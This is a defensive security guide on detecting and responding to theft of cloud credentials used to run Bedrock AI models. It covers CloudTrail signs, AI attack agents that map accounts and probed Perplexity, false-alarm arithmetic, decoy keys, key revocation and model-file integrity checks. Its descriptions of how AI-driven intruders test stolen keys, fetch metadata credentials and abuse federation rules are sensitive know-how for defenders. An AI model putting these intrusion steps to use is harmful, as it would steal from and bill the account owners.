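A thief with a large batch of keys first has to find out which ones can run models. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) describes how this testing looks to the monitoring company Datadog. The testing tools look up which AWS account a key belongs to, list the models available in several regions, and then send a very small prompt. One tool also checks the account's promotional credits, presumably because a key to an account with credits is worth more.

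The test prompt asks for an answer of at most four tokens and usually goes to a cheap model. CloudTrail can record the number of tokens in each answer, so a defender can search for tiny answers even without prompt logging. The two main ways to call a model on Bedrock appear in the log as Converse and InvokeModel. McCloskey found tools that used each, so a rule that covers only one will miss some thieves.

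Refused requests can also be a sign of a stolen account. Anthropic requires new Bedrock customers to submit a form describing their intended use before they can run its Claude models. If a company has never tried to use Claude but its log shows an error about the missing form, an intruder may be trying to run Claude through the company's account.

Datadog sells ready-made rules for some related signs. *Amazon Bedrock console activity* detects requests that normally come only from Amazon's web console but arrive with an access key. *Creation of new AWS Bedrock long term access key* detects new Bedrock keys without an expiry date, which an intruder might create to keep access after losing the first key.

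### Speed, proxies and labels

AI agents have changed how an intrusion looks in the logs. Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* reconstructs one run with CyberStrikeAI, an AI attack tool, that involved eight identities in four AWS accounts over 16 days. The calls in the title came about 2.5 milliseconds apart, far too fast for someone clicking through a console.

Speed shows that a program is at work, but many legitimate programs are just as fast. Elastic's *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* lists inventory scripts, deployment tools and security scanners as likely causes of false alarms, since all of them look through an account quickly. Defenders need a list of the accounts that run such tools so that they can investigate bursts of API calls from any other account.

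The 16 days pose a different problem, because a rule that examines each identity separately might raise eight small alerts in two weeks, and somebody still has to notice that they are related.

Network addresses are less useful for spotting a stolen account than they used to be. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that Wiz linked, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. The intruder sent almost every request through a different proxy, many of them on home internet connections, and used more than 220 addresses against a single target. Blocking each address after use achieves almost nothing. But few real users change address with every request, so the constant changes are suspicious.

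These agents are also careless, often putting words such as "pentest" or "probe" and a running task number into user names and the names of things they create. Defenders can search for these labels today, but an operator could easily remove them, so their absence is only weak evidence that an account hasn't been stolen.

| Sign in the log | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Identity check, list of models in several regions, tiny prompt | A developer testing a new set-up |
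| First model call by a role that never used one | A new feature |
| A server's credential used from a browser or a home network | An engineer looking for a fault |
| A new network address for almost every request | A company network with many exits |
| Dozens of requests to different services within a second | An inventory or security tool |
| A supplier's role in use after months of silence | A job that runs once or twice a year |
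| A new Bedrock key that never expires | Packaged software that accepts only a fixed key |
| Names containing "pentest" | A test that the company ordered |

The sign about suppliers comes from the Qubole campaign. A simple alert on an account's first use after a long gap would have worked in most of the environments Morrow and colleagues observed.

### What the AntiFox attacks left out of the cloud's log

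AntiFox is a modified version of ARTEX, the agent program that attackers used to hunt for AI keys. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports on attacks that the security company Arctic Wolf disclosed in November 2026. In some, intruders took over web servers by a route that Arctic Wolf couldn't determine, then searched the applications' files for database logins and other secrets. In others, they already had valid AWS credentials and used them to map the victim's accounts, databases and storage.

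CloudTrail doesn't record someone opening a settings file on a web server, because that involves no request to AWS. The intruder first appears in CloudTrail when they use the stolen key, and those requests carry a genuine credential. To catch the theft itself, defenders need logs from the web server. Arctic Wolf recommends watching such servers for unexpected files and commands, and turning on detailed logs of access to stored data.

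eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026) reports that the intruders reached production secrets even though AWS refused some of their requests, and that gaps in CloudTrail affect detection. A defender who sees a long run of refusals may conclude that the permissions worked. The entry that matters could be the one success among them.

### The failed attempt on Perplexity

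In early December 2026, Perplexity, an AI search company, described a failed attempt to breach its systems. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attacker wanted credentials for the company's Bedrock models. The attacker began in late October by registering a handful of disposable accounts on Perplexity's service rather than using stolen ones.

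On 2 November an AI agent took over and sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Among other things, it tried to make Perplexity's servers fetch credentials from the metadata service, the method that worked in AWS's scenario. Perplexity says two controls stopped it. One checks every outside address before a server fetches it, and the other checks whether an account has permission to see what it requests. The company's own AI agent platform detected the activity in the application logs and alerted the security team.

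The agent also tried to guess the names of secret files in Perplexity's storage. CloudTrail recorded 3,681 failed lookups over 14 hours, or about four a minute. A daily count of failures would have revealed them, but the rate was too low to trigger an alarm set for thousands of requests a minute. CloudTrail logs lookups of individual files only if the customer has turned that setting on, so Perplexity presumably had.

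This is the company's own version, and it has reason to stress that its controls held. But Perplexity also found the attacker's server, which exposed more than 10,000 files, and these showed that the agent had more success at another company. There, the agent found a customer's OAuth token in the deleted history of a code project. The token still worked, so the agent could take administrator control of that customer's workspace without making thousands of guesses.

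### Ten thefts in a million sessions

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when thefts are rare. If ten of a company's one million monthly sessions are thefts, a detector that catches 90% of thefts and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest sessions would catch about nine thefts and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

- True alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are thefts: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

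About one alert in 112 is real. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each, the month's alerts take 168 hours, roughly one person's working month. A real theft may wait in the queue for days while the charges grow.

Catching more thefts hardly helps, because a detector that caught all ten instead of nine would add only one true alert. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help more. It would leave 100 false alarms, and about one alert in 12 would be real.

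Combining signs has a larger effect. Suppose a second sign, such as a first-ever model call, appears in 80% of thefts and 1% of honest sessions, and the two signs are independent. If the company investigates only sessions with both signs, it catches 10 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 7.2 thefts on average and gets about ten false alarms. Roughly 42% of alerts are then real, and checking them takes under three hours a month. However, the company misses nearly three thefts instead of one.

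In practice, signs are seldom independent. An engineer on a business trip may log in from a new address, on a new device and at odd hours. If the second sign appeared in 20% of the first detector's false alarms instead of 1%, about 200 false alarms would remain, and only 3.5% of alerts would be real. The best combinations use signs with different innocent causes, such as an unusual network and an unusual use of permissions.

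A company can examine sessions that show both signs first, and respond to those with only one sign with a mild measure, such as a lower spending limit or, if the account belongs to a person, a fresh MFA check. Revoking a production key on an alert that is wrong 99 times in 100 would cause more outages than most thefts do.

### Decoy keys

A decoy key is a credential that no program or employee has any reason to use. The company leaves it where a thief would look and sets an alert for any use of it. Legitimate use is close to zero, so there are few false alarms. If three of ten thieves try the decoy and the company's own security scanner sets it off twice, three of the five alerts are real.

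The decoy credentials that hrbrmstr planted belonged to a role whose policy refuses every action. When a machine in Tokyo tried the stolen credentials on Bedrock, AWS refused all 19 calls, and each left a record. Because the thief acts quickly, the alarm can come within seconds of the theft. A machine in Brussels never appeared in the logs of the decoy servers, and hrbrmstr learned of it only because it used a decoy credential.

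The meaning of an alarm from a decoy key depends on where the company put the key. A decoy in a public project may mostly catch scanners, because security firms quickly test keys that appear there, as the SANS contributor found. A decoy in a private notebook, on a build server or in an agent's configuration file raises an alarm only after someone has read what is stored there. If each place has its own decoy, the company can also tell from the alarm where the intruder has been. It should then assume that the intruder has all the real keys stored nearby and revoke them.

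A decoy can't detect a thief who never finds it, and someone who already has a working API key for inference may use the key without ever looking through the company's files. Decoys therefore complement the behavioural signs but don't replace them.

### Ending the access

Once a theft is likely, the first step is to disable the credential. This stops the thief as well as deleting it would, and can be undone if an administrator picked the wrong key. Teams often hesitate because a product depends on the same key. At the $6,250 an hour worked out earlier for a busy reseller, waiting two hours for a convenient moment would cost $12,500, which a company can weigh against two hours of outage.

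Disabling or deleting the key may not end the access, because the intruder may have used it to obtain something else.

| What the intruder may also have | What ends it |
|---|---|
| A temporary credential issued from the key | A policy that refuses it; otherwise it can last up to 36 hours for a user and 12 for a role |
| An open session in the web console | Refusing all sessions that began before a chosen time |
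| A refresh token for an outside program | Revoking the program's grant |
| A new user, password, access key or Bedrock key | Deleting each one |
| A role that now trusts the intruder's own account | Restoring the trust policy |
| Control of a server that has a role | Closing the flaw and rebuilding the server |
| Other credentials that the account could read | Replacing every one of them |

On AWS, an administrator can give a role a policy that denies every session issued before a set time. Legitimate programs then have to request new temporary credentials, which most do automatically. An intruder who still controls the server can do the same, so revoking sessions works only if the company also cuts off the intruder's access to the server. That is why AWS's checklist starts with the flaw in the web application. A key leaked in a public file is simpler to deal with, because the thief has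 no server from which to fetch another.

A customer can't revoke a supplier's credentials, so in a case like Qubole's, the customer has to remove the supplier from the role's trust policy and block the sessions the intruder has already started.

### Removing what the intruder added

Intruders often create their own access soon after arriving. Datadog Security Labs' *Tales from the cloud trenches* recommends alerts for a new or changed password for an existing user, temporary credentials issued to a user, a change to single sign-on, and a policy that makes somebody an administrator. Each of these can outlast the key the intruder started with.

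The search has to cover more than one identity. Underhill (2026) reports in *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* that an intruder compromised 19 AWS users and roles. This appears to be the eight-minute intrusion described earlier, in which the attacker also ran Bedrock models. A team that revoked only the first credential would have left 18 other identities under the intruder's control.

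Bedrock's API keys are easy to overlook during clean-up because an older checklist may cover only ordinary access keys. Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* describes them as a new kind of long-lived credential. Amazon's console creates a user to hold each long-term Bedrock key. Deleting the key doesn't delete that user, so the team should delete both.

Removing stored keys doesn't rule out this problem. In one intrusion that McCarthy and Ramati describe, the intruder used stolen credentials for a company's code service to add new branches. Because of a carelessly written federation rule, the cloud trusted programs that ran from those branches and gave them temporary credentials. The intruder also took a service account's token from the company's container cluster and used it to collect the tokens of every other program on the same machine. One of these tokens led to control of the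 whole cluster. To clean up after such an intrusion, a company has to correct the rule, delete the branches and replace all the tokens on the machine.

### Tracing what the intruder read or changed

The next step is to list everything the stolen identity did, in every region and service. AWS recommends tracing all activity in the session, not only Bedrock calls, and matching the times with network and application logs. Requests that made changes, such as creating a user, need attention first. Defenders then check which files the intruder read or copied, and repeat the search for every other identity the intruder reached.

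If nobody had turned on logs of individual file reads, the team can't show that the intruder didn't copy the weights, so the cautious assumption is that the intruder copied everything the account could read. Network records may help rule out some copying. For example, a server that sent out only two gigabytes during the intrusion can't have sent a 140-gigabyte model. But an intruder with a storage key could have downloaded the model directly from the cloud provider.

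AWS warns that if an intruder sent personal or medical data through a company's model, the company may be legally required to notify the people concerned. Without prompt logging, the company can't recover the text and has to decide whether to notify them based on incomplete evidence.

### Checking the model files

If the stolen account could write to a registry or its storage, the team has to check whether the published model is still the original. The usual method is to compute a cryptographic hash of each stored file and compare it with the one recorded at release. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. Hashing a 140-gigabyte model at half a gigabyte a second takes less than five minutes.

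The team should compute the hash from the file itself because the registry entry may look correct even when the file behind it is different, as in IBM's tests. The recorded hash has to come from a place the intruder couldn't write to, since someone who can replace both the model and its hash can make them match.

A digital signature solves part of this problem. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who can only write to storage can't produce a valid signature, but one who controls the release pipeline may be able to get a bad model signed as genuine.

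Both methods show only that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded its hash or signed it. If the intruder altered the training data or code before that, the hash of the bad model will match. The team has to check the training data and code as well, and perhaps retrain from a copy made before the intrusion. It shouldn't load a suspicious file to see whether it works, because files in some model formats can run commands when loaded.

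If the hash doesn't match, the publisher should withdraw the model, restore a clean copy and warn everyone who downloaded it during the intrusion.

### Contacting the provider about the charges

TechRadar reports that a breach at the hosting company Railway led to $740,000 in fraudulent AI charges. The provider usually decides whether to reduce such a bill.

The provider can judge a request to cancel charges more easily if the company states when the abuse began and ended, which identities were involved and which calls it doesn't recognise. If the log includes token counts, the company can calculate the intruder's share of the bill instead of disputing the whole amount. It should also explain what it has already revoked, since a provider has little reason to cancel charges while the abuse continues.

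Although this step comes last, the company should contact the provider early, because the provider may be able to suspend model access for the whole account if spending continues and the company can't find the source. The bill also helps show whether the earlier steps worked. Billing lags behind use, so charges can appear for some hours after the last real request. But if the usage records show new requests made after the earlier steps, the intruder still has a way in.
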